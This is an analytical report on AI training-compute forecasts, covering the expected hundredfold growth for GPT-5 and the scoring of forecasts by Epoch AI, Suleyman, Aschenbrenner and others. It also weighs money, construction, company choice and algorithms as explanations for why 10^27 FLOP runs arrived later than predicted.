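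Most people expected GPT-5 much sooner. Epoch AI recalls that many thought OpenAI would release a model by that name as early as November 2023, eight months after GPT-4. To reach a hundred times GPT-4's training compute by then, compute would have had to grow a thousandfold a year, or thirteenfold a year for a release at the end of 2024. A forecaster who trusted the trend and knew the real release date would have predicted 8 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-5, which is still 16 times too large but much closer than the hundredfold figure.

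Josh You of Epoch AI made a similar point to Transformer after GPT-5 came out. To train a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to increase its computing capacity tenfold a year, which he considered unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require fivefold growth a year, which he thought might be feasible.

Transformer rounds the size of a hundredfold GPT-5 to 10^27 FLOP and applies it to pretraining alone. The rounding halves the figure, which makes a large difference to the estimated number of chips needed.

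### What the head of OpenAI Japan meant

Tadao Nagasaki, the head of OpenAI Japan, made the best-known public statement of the hundredfold figure at a business conference in early September 2024. He said that a model called GPT Next would "evolve nearly 100 times based on past achievements", according to a machine translation of a Japanese news report quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s lead Japan exec teases ‘GPT Next’*. His slide showed a "GPT-3 Era" in 2021, a "GPT-4 Era" in 2023 and GPT Next in 2024. It is unclear whether he also said the 2024 date aloud.

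The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* describes similar timelines that two other people had presented that May. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, showed a graphic at the company's Build conference that suggested a much more powerful OpenAI model by the end of 2024. An OpenAI researcher at a Paris technology fair also placed GPT Next in that year. The article gives no multiple for either presentation, so neither counts as a forecast of a hundredfold increase.

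News outlets disagreed about what Nagasaki was measuring. The Decoder took the hundredfold increase to be in performance. DailyAI's *OpenAI Japan CEO talks about “GPT Next”* (2024) described it as an increase in processing power, but warned that it was nearly impossible to tell what he was quantifying or what he was comparing it with. TelecomLive's *OpenAI Japan CEO opens up about GPT-Next* cited reports that the improvement would come from a better architecture rather than vast computing resources. That would make it a forecast of effective compute, though TelecomLive was relying on other outlets and a rough translation.

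The executive who extrapolated from "past achievements" and arrived at nearly 100 was probably thinking of training compute, or of a chart based on it. Training compute rose 70-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas effective compute rose about 1,500-fold if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Epoch has assumed elsewhere.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the news site Mashable that GPT Next was a placeholder name and that the graph was an illustration of how much stronger the models might become over time. The Decoder doubted this because OpenAI and Microsoft had both presented similar timelines. But the slide's title, "OpenAI Vision", supports the spokesperson's account, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2023 that it was very hard to predict when such models would arrive.

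Nagasaki's score depends almost entirely on which meaning he intended:

| Meaning of "100 times" | Training compute implied (FLOP) | Error, compared with GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10^27 | 4 to 18 times too large |
| Effective compute | about 3 × 10^26 | Within the estimated range |
| Performance | None | Cannot be scored |

The effective-compute row is based on the same threefold annual gain. At that rate, algorithms would have become about seven times as efficient between GPT-4's release and the end of 2024, so OpenAI would have needed only about 14 times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4.5 came out two months into 2025 and used an estimated 6 to 27 times GPT-4's training compute, based on its hardware. If Nagasaki meant effective compute, his forecast was one of the better ones that year. If he meant training compute, he was at least 23 months early, because no reported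 run had reached 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

The evidence doesn't show which he meant. Anyone who read the statement as a promise of 100 times as many operations was relying on a translated phrase and a bar chart with no stated unit.

### Epoch's explanation of GPT-5's size

Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If OpenAI had given it that name, GPT-5 would have been a roughly tenfold step, short of the hundredfold forecast. OpenAI instead gave the name to a smaller model, and Epoch AI explained the choice in September 2025.

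According to Epoch, until 2024 developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem before answering. With these techniques, Epoch argues, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

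Because post-training was so small, tripling it was also far cheaper. In Epoch's illustrative example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add $4 million. Any company that got the same improvement from either would start with post-training.

The new techniques also let developers match an older model with less pretraining. Epoch estimates the saving at about tenfold, so a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training and match the performance of the $202 million model. Epoch calls this estimate rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. GPT-5's estimated total is 2.4 to 11 times smaller than GPT-4.5's, which is consistent with a roughly tenfold saving.

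This explains how OpenAI could outperform GPT-4.5 with a smaller model, but the company could also have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 or post-trained a smaller model until the total compute matched. Epoch says it did neither because post-training is hard to scale up. Researchers have to test many variations, and each test takes longer on a large model because the model has to attempt the tasks it is learning from. They also need many good tasks, which take time to design and collect.

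OpenAI had little time because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and customers had been waiting almost two years for a GPT-5. Epoch believes that OpenAI therefore scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could by the summer of 2025. A new, larger pretraining run would have taken several months before post-training could begin.

OpenAI also needed chips for experiments. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, counting both experiments and final training runs. These numbers come from projections published by the news site The Information, and the 2024 figure depends on how OpenAI spreads the cost of its hardware over time. At the H100 rate of 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, GPT-5's final run would have cost about $60 million, less than 1 per cent of the 2025 total. GPT-5 probably took more compute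 to develop in total than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to serve. Epoch gives this reason less weight, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

The whole account is an inference by outsiders, and Epoch qualifies most of its steps with "likely". Later data supports the claim about post-training. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI gained 22 points on Anthropic's capability index with almost no change in pretraining loss. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o.

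### OpenAI's chips at the start of 2025

According to You's estimates in Transformer, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. That would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible".

A hundredfold increase over GPT-4's training compute was not feasible. Training GPT-4 reportedly took 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. A hundred times as much compute in the same time would take 2.5 million A100s, or about 800,000 H100s if each is three times as fast.

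Transformer also cites an estimate that serving users took 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute. Applied to 500,000 chips, that leaves 280,000 for all training and experiments:

| Run | Chips | Share of all OpenAI's chips | Share of chips not serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP, You's minimum | 200,000 | 40% | 71% |
| 10^27 FLOP, using half the chips | 250,000 | 50% | 89% |
| 100 times GPT-4 | 800,000 | 160% | 286% |

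The minimum of 200,000 H100s is optimistic. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that many would take almost five months to perform 10^27 operations, and finishing in three months would require about 325,000. OpenAI could have finished in three months with 200,000 only by using 8-bit arithmetic for much of the run.

The total of 500,000 may also overstate OpenAI's computing power, because it probably includes older chips. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. If OpenAI used 44 per cent of that for its customers, it had about 216,000 left, and You's minimum run would have taken nearly all of them.

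The same run looks much smaller when measured over a whole year, because using 200,000 of 500,000 chips for three months takes only a tenth of the year's chip-time. At the H100 rate it would have cost about $1.2 billion, or 13 per cent of OpenAI's projected research compute for 2025. The problem was giving up so many chips at once, in the months when OpenAI's researchers were working out how to scale reinforcement learning.

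Experiments also affect how much a later run is worth. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before it commits to a large run. A company that cancels its experiments to free up chips risks using them on a method that is about to become obsolete.

Data center capacity, as well as choice, limited GPT-5's training compute. Transformer reports that xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only single site large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI would have had to link several sites, which is less efficient, or wait for the Abilene data center.

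OpenAI's later behaviour fits You's argument well. GPT-6 Astra used just under 10^27 FLOP and was trained on about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. These were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, close to the number that You thought a 10^27 FLOP run would need. A cluster of that size would have taken half or more of OpenAI's computing power at the start of 2025, but only about 15 per cent by the end of that year, when the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

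However, You's arithmetic does not independently confirm Epoch's account. He works at Epoch and gave feedback on its essay about GPT-5, and Transformer used Epoch's research as a key source.

### Whether returns to pretraining had fallen

Some observers gave a simpler explanation, which was that larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough to be worthwhile. Headlines to that effect appeared in the autumn of 2024, and GPT-4.5's poor reception a few months later seemed to confirm them. GPT-5's small size then looked like an admission by OpenAI that scaling was over.

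This explanation overlaps with Epoch's, because if larger pretraining runs had become less rewarding, post-training would have been an even better use of each chip. The two explanations differ on what OpenAI would have done with more chips. On Epoch's account, it would have returned to larger runs once it had enough chips for both those and post-training, but if returns to pretraining had fallen permanently, it would have kept its runs small.

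xAI's experience gives the pessimists some support. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". But Lohn's point was that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithms, in which case Grok 4 is evidence about the returns to compute without better methods.

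The pretraining losses that Pachocki published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) allow a more direct test, because they measure pretraining separately from reasoning. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) notes that step-by-step reasoning does not lower the loss, and Kaplan writes that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

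The early figures suggest falling returns. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, an improvement of 0.08. Mustafa Suleyman said GPT-4 took five times the compute of GPT-3.5. GPT-4.5 used 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute and lowered the loss by about 0.034, to 0.876. If Suleyman was right, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by two and a half to five times less than it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

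Part of that decline is normal, since each increase in compute usually lowers the loss by less than the one before. OpenAI also measured the losses on its own code, so GPT-4 may have gained an advantage over GPT-3.5 just from having more code in its training data. Even so, the losses are consistent with OpenAI having trained a much larger model and found the improvement disappointing.

The later figures rule out a permanent plateau. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data as rare evidence from inside a closed company that pretraining was still improving.

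Loss fell slowly over those years partly because OpenAI pretrained few larger models and put its effort elsewhere, so the slow decline is weak evidence of poor returns. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 came out over about eleven months with almost identical losses, which suggests that OpenAI kept building on the same or very similar pretrained models.

Better algorithms or data must have contributed most of the rapid improvement in 2026, unless OpenAI made an enormous and undisclosed increase in compute between the original GPT-6 Astra and version 6.2. The improvement also doesn't show, then, that adding compute alone had become more effective. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, which is 0.115 below GPT-4.5's. At the rate of improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, OpenAI would have needed at least several hundred times GPT-4.5's compute to reach that loss. The original GPT-6 Astra used at most about eight times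 GPT-4.5's compute.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers another explanation. On this account OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for about two years and failed. It solved the problem with a model code-named Spud, which it released as GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and then used its accumulated chips for several larger runs in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that about two years of research came together in Spud. The timing fits as well, since Spud was ready around March, close to the point where the decline steepens in the analysis by Cotra and colleagues.

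gw presents this only as the hypothesis that others have to beat, and much of it rests on what the author calls common knowledge. If it is right, Epoch's account makes GPT-5's size look more deliberate than it was. OpenAI may have chosen post-training partly because it did not yet know how to make a larger pretraining run work.

OpenAI eventually returned to larger runs. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, told reporters that OpenAI had used Astra's large GPU cluster for pretraining, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if it believed pretraining had stopped improving its models. But it had gained more chips and better methods by then, so the return to larger runs fits Epoch's explanation and gw's equally well.

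### Forecasts made after GPT-5

Epoch AI predicted on 26 September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training could not keep growing so much faster than everything else. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months. Tripling post-training would then take as much extra compute as tripling pretraining, which would remove the compute saving that had kept GPT-5 small.

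The prediction was correct. Astra's estimated compute is 7.5 times the bottom of the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5 and 1.6 times the top, though if GPT-4.5 was near the top, a fairly modest error in Astra's estimate could reverse the result. Epoch gave no date or probability, so there is no timing error to calculate.

Epoch also thought that training compute might return to its old trend of about fivefold growth a year, though perhaps not for long. The largest runs have grown more slowly than that. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, OpenAI's largest run grew between 1.4-fold and 3.8-fold a year. Compute grew about 18-fold in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra, but most of that growth made up for GPT-5's unusually small training run.

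The hundredfold rule was even less accurate for GPT-6 than for GPT-5. Two hundredfold increases from GPT-4 would have brought training compute to 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 200 times what Astra used. Astra used about 43 times as much compute as GPT-4, so OpenAI had released two new generations without increasing training compute a hundredfold.

In late 2025, You made a more specific forecast, telling Transformer that no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would appear until 2027. The word "new" allowed for a suggestion that xAI had already completed such a run. Transformer considered the suggestion dubious, and Epoch's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 do not support it.

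With less than four weeks of 2026 left, his forecast has held so far. Astra's estimated training compute is just under the threshold, and the estimate may include post-training, in which case its pretraining used even less. If OpenAI disclosed that Astra's pretraining alone exceeded 10^27 FLOP, You's date would be almost four months late. That would still be a much smaller error than in *AI 2027*, which placed a model of that size in late 2025.

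GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased November model are harder to rule out, because OpenAI has published their losses but not their compute. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Huang has also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next models. If those GPUs are Grace Blackwell chips running at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform 10^27 operations in about a month.

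The clearest candidate for 2027 is Anthropic's next large model, if Vladimir Nesov guessed its size correctly in the reply to backslashN. You's forecast probably did not depend on Anthropic's decision to delay that run, since a run of several months starting in late November or December would also have finished in 2027.

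## Construction, money or choice: what explains the errors

The table lists the forecasts scored in the earlier sections. It leaves out questions that Metaculus annulled and forecasts for 2028 or later. Errors marked "at least" were still growing on 5 December 2026.

| Forecaster | Date made | Basis | Prediction | Outcome | Timing error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Crowd | Largest run costs $35 million by the end of 2024 | $191 million | Over 2 years late | 5.5 times too small |
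| Anthropic's pitch deck | April 2023 | Company plan | A model of about 10^25 FLOP within 18 months | 1.6 to 3.6 × 10^25 | On time | 1.6 to 3.6 times too small |
| Metaculus | 2023 | Crowd | Most expensive run of 2023 costs $128 million | $178 million | No date | 1.4 times too small |
| Metaculus | 2023 | Crowd | Largest cluster of 2023 has 27,900 GPUs | 50,900 | No date | 1.8 times too small |
| Popular view of GPT-5 | From 2023 | Earlier GPT models | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 | No single date | 42 times too large |
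| Suleyman, on Inflection | September 2023 | Company plan | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP by March 2025 | 10^25 | At least 21 months early, counting any company | 210 times too large |
| Suleyman, on the industry | September 2023 | Judgement | 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP by September 2026 | 9 × 10^26 | At least 3 months early | 23 times too large |
| Benaich | October 2023 | Judgement | A $1 billion run within a year | Depends on the price of compute | A few months to 2 years early | Not scored |
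| Patel and Nishball | June 2024 | Hardware | 6 × 10^26 FLOP from 100,000 H100s in 100 days | 4.6 × 10^26 | No date | 1.3 times too large |
| Aschenbrenner, on sites | June 2024 | Trend and hardware | 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | 1.1 million expected in July 2026 | On time | About right |
| Aschenbrenner's growth rate, applied to runs | June 2024 | Trend | 10^27 FLOP in December 2025 | None reported | At least 11 months early | 2.5 times too large in September 2026 |
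| Zuckerberg | July 2024 | Company plan | Llama 4 with 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.2 × 10^25, preliminary | Not scored | 7 times too large |
| Nagasaki, if he meant training compute | September 2024 | Earlier GPT models | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2024 | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 | At least 23 months early | 4 to 18 times too large |
| Metaculus | By October 2024 | Crowd | $379 million in 2024, or 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^25 | Under 2 months early | 6 times too large |
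| Metaculus | By October 2024 | Crowd | $873 million in 2025, or 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 8 months early | 1.4 times too large |
| Nesov, on Anthropic | Late 2024 | Hardware | 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in 2025 | 7.5 × 10^25, by his revised guess | At least 11 months early | 7 to 13 times too large |
| Growth trend from GPT-4 | Calculated afterwards | Trend | 10^26 FLOP in March 2024 | February 2025 | 11 months early | 13 per cent too small in February 2025 |
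| Growth trend from GPT-4 | Calculated afterwards | Trend | 10^27 FLOP in September 2025 | None reported | At least 14 months early | 4.7 times too large in September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-0 | April 2025 | Hardware | 10^27 FLOP by late 2025 | None reported | At least 11 months early | 2.2 times too large |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-1 | April 2025 | Hardware | 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | At least 9 months early | 8 times too large |
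| Epoch AI | May 2025 | Trend | 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 | 1 to 4 known | No date | 2.5 to 10 times too many |
| Manifold | June 2025 | Crowd | GPT-5 with 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP or more (60 per cent) | 5 × 10^25 | No date | At least 9 times too large |
| Epoch AI | September 2025 | Company incentives | GPT-6 uses more compute than GPT-4.5 | Probably correct | No date | None |
| Manifold | October 2025 | Crowd | A 10^27 model by the end of 2025 (57 per cent) | None reported | At least 11 months early | 2 times too large |
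| Musk | Late 2025 | Company plan | Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | Unreleased | At least 8 months early | Not scored |
| You | Late 2025 | Hardware | No new 10^27 pretraining run before 2027 | None reported | None so far | None |
| RAND forecasters | December 2025 | Crowd | An American 10^27 model by the end of May 2027 (81 per cent) | Open | Open | Open |

Of the forecasts made after GPT-4's release, nearly all that missed by a wide margin were too early or too large. Company heads made the largest errors. The growth trend was fairly accurate in February 2025 and then became steadily less so. Analysts who counted hardware predicted sites well but training runs badly. Metaculus users came closest overall, mostly on questions about cost. Only the 2022 tournament's forecasts were much too late, and participants made them before they knew what GPT-4 had cost.

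The early forecasts are not independent evidence, though, because all four missed due to the lack of a single training run. If one company had released a 10^27 FLOP model in December 2025, *AI 2027* and the Manifold traders would have been right, Aschenbrenner's growth rate would have given the correct month, and the growth trend would have been only three months early.

Each possible cause would leave different evidence. If money was short, chips and powered sites should have lacked buyers. If construction was slow, developers should have had paid orders still awaiting delivery or electricity. If companies chose smaller runs, enough connected chips for a larger run should have been in use on other jobs.

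### Money

Money was a serious obstacle in 2023, at least for start-ups. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the H100 rate used earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.2 billion, nearly three times what Anthropic spent. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken more than a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending that year.

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or close to $40 billion a year. The run of 10^27 FLOP would cost 3 per cent of that. Revenue grew almost as dramatically. The table compares the cost of the run with the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, as estimated by Epoch AI (2026):

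| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Cost of a 10^27 run as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 57% |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 19% |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4% |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 1% |

These shares are based on H100 prices throughout, so the later ones are probably too high. They also cover only the cost of using the chips. Buying enough H100s to finish in 100 days would have cost about $17.5 billion at the same prices, which explains why companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware.

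When an AI company rents computing capacity, someone else has to borrow to build it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the $50 billion construction plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion.

Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using Anthropic's payments to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the hardware, and Broadcom, which profits when developers install more TPUs, covers losses on $30 billion of the loans. The other $4.5 billion lacks Broadcom's protection and carries 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest protected part. Its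 lenders are also repaid last, so the difference in rates overstates the value of Broadcom's protection.

The remaining $15.2 billion or so finances data centres at five sites. Google partly protects those lenders, but they had to lend before the buildings existed.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence for this is good in Anthropic's case, especially because investors arranged much of the debt before its revenue jumped in 2026. It is weaker for a start-up whose suppliers won't guarantee its loans. It also comes from late 2025 and 2026, after several of the missed forecast dates had passed.

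Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before it invests) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Since GPT-4's release, capital spending had grown about 70 per cent a year and cash flow about 23 per cent. If those trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Projected backwards from that point, the same trends put capital spending at about 60 per cent of cash flow when xAI released Grok 3 and about 80 per cent at the end of 2025. These companies could therefore still pay for construction out of current income when the forecast 10^27 runs failed to appear.

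Oracle had already reached the crossing point, while Microsoft would reach it in about the third quarter of 2028 if the trends continue. Changing the starting date of the cash-flow trend moves the combined crossing by a quarter in either direction. All five companies remain profitable, because the cost of a data centre reduces profits only gradually over its life.

The squeeze on cash did not stop companies from spending in 2026 either. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had fallen to $1.2 billion from about $26 billion a year earlier. Yet between January and July, Wall Street analysts raised their forecast of 2026 AI capital spending from roughly $485 billion to $730 billion.

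The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck in AI construction. Its article, which introduces a panel of executives from the AI chip rental companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch's figure is $38 billion. At those prices, the ten-gigawatt cluster that Aschenbrenner projected for 2028 would cost $380 billion to $500 billion, so money may well limit the runs forecast for the end of the decade. But a run of 10^27 FLOP needs only a small part of a one-gigawatt site.

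Rental prices are the most direct test of whether money was short. If chips had lacked buyers, the cost of renting them should have fallen. Instead, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply was tight and that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 per cent in 2026. This makes a general shortage of money unlikely, though a particular company could still have been short of it.

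### Construction

Some chips did sit unused until buildings were ready. Only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were working by then, depending on the assumed delay. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks.

A queue of this size is normal in a fast-growing industry. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled during 2025, so even a steady three-month delay would leave about a fifth to a quarter of all the chips ever sold waiting to be installed. The delay could make a run start three to six months late, but it could not by itself push a run from 2025 to 2027.

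For the 10^26 milestone, slow construction explains more of the error. The growth trend had put the first 10^26 model in March 2024, but xAI had no site with 100,000 H100s until about September. Each of the 24,576-GPU clusters that Meta described that March, however, could have trained such a model in about four months. With two more months for testing, Meta could have released it in September 2024, five months before Grok 3. If so, a lack of hardware accounts for at most about six of the eleven months by which the trend's date was too early.

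OpenAI may have had enough chips even earlier. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, which could perform 10^26 operations in a month. But OpenAI would have had to connect all of them and stop serving ChatGPT.

Limits on construction ruled out the largest forecasts. To finish Suleyman's 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 8.6 months, a developer would have needed about 2.7 million H100s running in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation. The largest site expected by September 2026 would have the equivalent of 1.1 million. His hundredfold model needed 270,000 H100s for the same length of time before March 2025, when the largest working cluster had only just grown from 100,000 to 200,000. Agent-1 could not have been trained on schedule either, because it needed the equivalent of 510,000 H100s from July 2025 and the largest site had around 300,000.

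Money could not have fixed those shortages in time. Epoch AI reports that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction but still longer than Suleyman's 18 months. xAI beat that pace at Colossus 1 only by converting an existing factory.

Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that some orders, including another 400,000 GPUs for OpenAI, were still to arrive in late 2026. Earlier delivery might have allowed a larger Astra, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed only about twelve more days on the existing chips.

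### Capacity without a run

By late 2025, the hardware for a 10^27 FLOP run existed. Lee calculated that in December Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. That is 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so the site could have reached 10^27 in nine or ten weeks. In the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI took to train GPT-4, the site could have done about 70 such runs, or 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A 10^27 run that started there in early December would have finished by mid-February 2026, more than six months before OpenAI released Astra.

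Lee's calculation has two weaknesses as evidence of choice. It counts simultaneous runs, and many small runs are easier to manage than one large run in which all the chips must exchange data. It also counts the chips' full capacity, whether or not Microsoft could spare them.

The whole site was probably not available for a single training run. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic had too few servers for its customers in April 2026, and paying Claude users ran into usage limits and outages. Axios also reports that a developer can't simply buy a large reserve of chips, because it often has to order capacity before it knows the demand, and unused capacity reduces its profit. A company that used a whole site for training for ten weeks would have had to disappoint customers, stop experiments or find other chips.

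xAI's rental agreement with Anthropic gives a rough price for this sacrifice. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. At 40 per cent utilisation, Colossus 1 would take 97 days to perform 10^27 operations. If xAI had kept the site for that long, it would have given up as much as $4 billion in rent, more than three times what the run would cost at the H100 rate. The true loss would be smaller because the $15 billion also covers chips at Colossus 2. Epoch also thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price.

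xAI made that agreement in 2026. Throughout the previous year it had kept Colossus 1 for itself, and from February 2025 it had enough H100s there to reach 10^27 FLOP in about six months. This makes xAI the clearest case of a company that had the chips and didn't report the run. Even so, xAI needed some of them for Grok's users and for the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4.

OpenAI's total stock of chips helps to separate scarcity from preference. Epoch expected that stock to grow about fourfold again in 2026. Assuming steady growth between Epoch's year-end estimates and 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, OpenAI's chips could have performed the following totals:

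| Year | Average H100-equivalents | Total possible (FLOP) | Share needed for a 10^27 run | Share used by OpenAI's main new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 210,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 38% | 5 to 21% (GPT-4.5) |
| 2025 | 900,000 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 9% | 0.4% (GPT-5) |
| 2026 | 3.7 million, projected | 4.6 × 10^28 | 2% | 2% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The table treats GPT-4.5 as a 2024 run because OpenAI released it in February 2025.

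In 2024 a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken more than a third of OpenAI's total computing capacity, including what it used to serve users. Hardly any company would commit that much to one run, so the limit was how many chips OpenAI had. By 2025 the share had fallen to 9 per cent. That was still a lot, particularly early in the year when OpenAI had the fewest chips, but the company used less than a twentieth of 10^27 FLOP on GPT-5. It put post-training and experiments ahead of a larger final run. Its budget was also growing quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount.

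Anthropic also had enough compute for a larger run. Epoch estimates that it had at least one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half of them at New Carlisle. Nesov's revised guess is that the company trained its Opus 4 series on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, at most 2.5 per cent of that later total.

Capacity may also look unused because a company tried a very large run and abandoned it, which outsiders can't distinguish from never trying. gw, for example, describes two years of unsuccessful attempts by OpenAI to scale up pretraining. A company may also have secretly finished a 10^27 run and never released the model. Chip counts are therefore evidence that a large run was possible, but not that managers decided against it.

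### Better algorithms

More efficient training gave companies a reason to choose smaller runs. Better algorithms let a model become more capable with the same compute or less, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argues in 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic seems to have expected something different. In early 2025 it said, in a message published by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Fable or Mythos may have met that expectation. The other models could also have grown while staying below 10^26, since Epoch's central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about a third of that. But few readers of the message would have guessed that most Claude models would still be below 10^26 almost two years later.

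Algorithmic progress alone does not explain why the growth in run sizes slowed. Algorithms had been improving for years while developers made their runs four or five times larger each year. Better algorithms make both small and large runs more useful. A developer with a method three times as efficient can match its old model for a third of the cost, or spend the same amount and build a better one.

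Algorithms would have had to become about ten times as efficient each year to keep effective compute growing at its earlier pace after Grok 3. Epoch has assumed a threefold improvement a year, and at that rate effective compute grew about 15-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 3. After Grok 3, the compute used in the largest reported run grew only 1.5-fold a year.

Some evidence points to faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, an increase METR's researchers attributed largely to help from AI. If the doubled pace applied to algorithmic efficiency, a threefold yearly gain would become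 ninefold, nearly enough to fill the gap. But METR measured what the models could do, which also depends on compute and data.

The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 supports the same conclusion. But improvement in its models' measured abilities did not speed up to match, and researchers have not agreed on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

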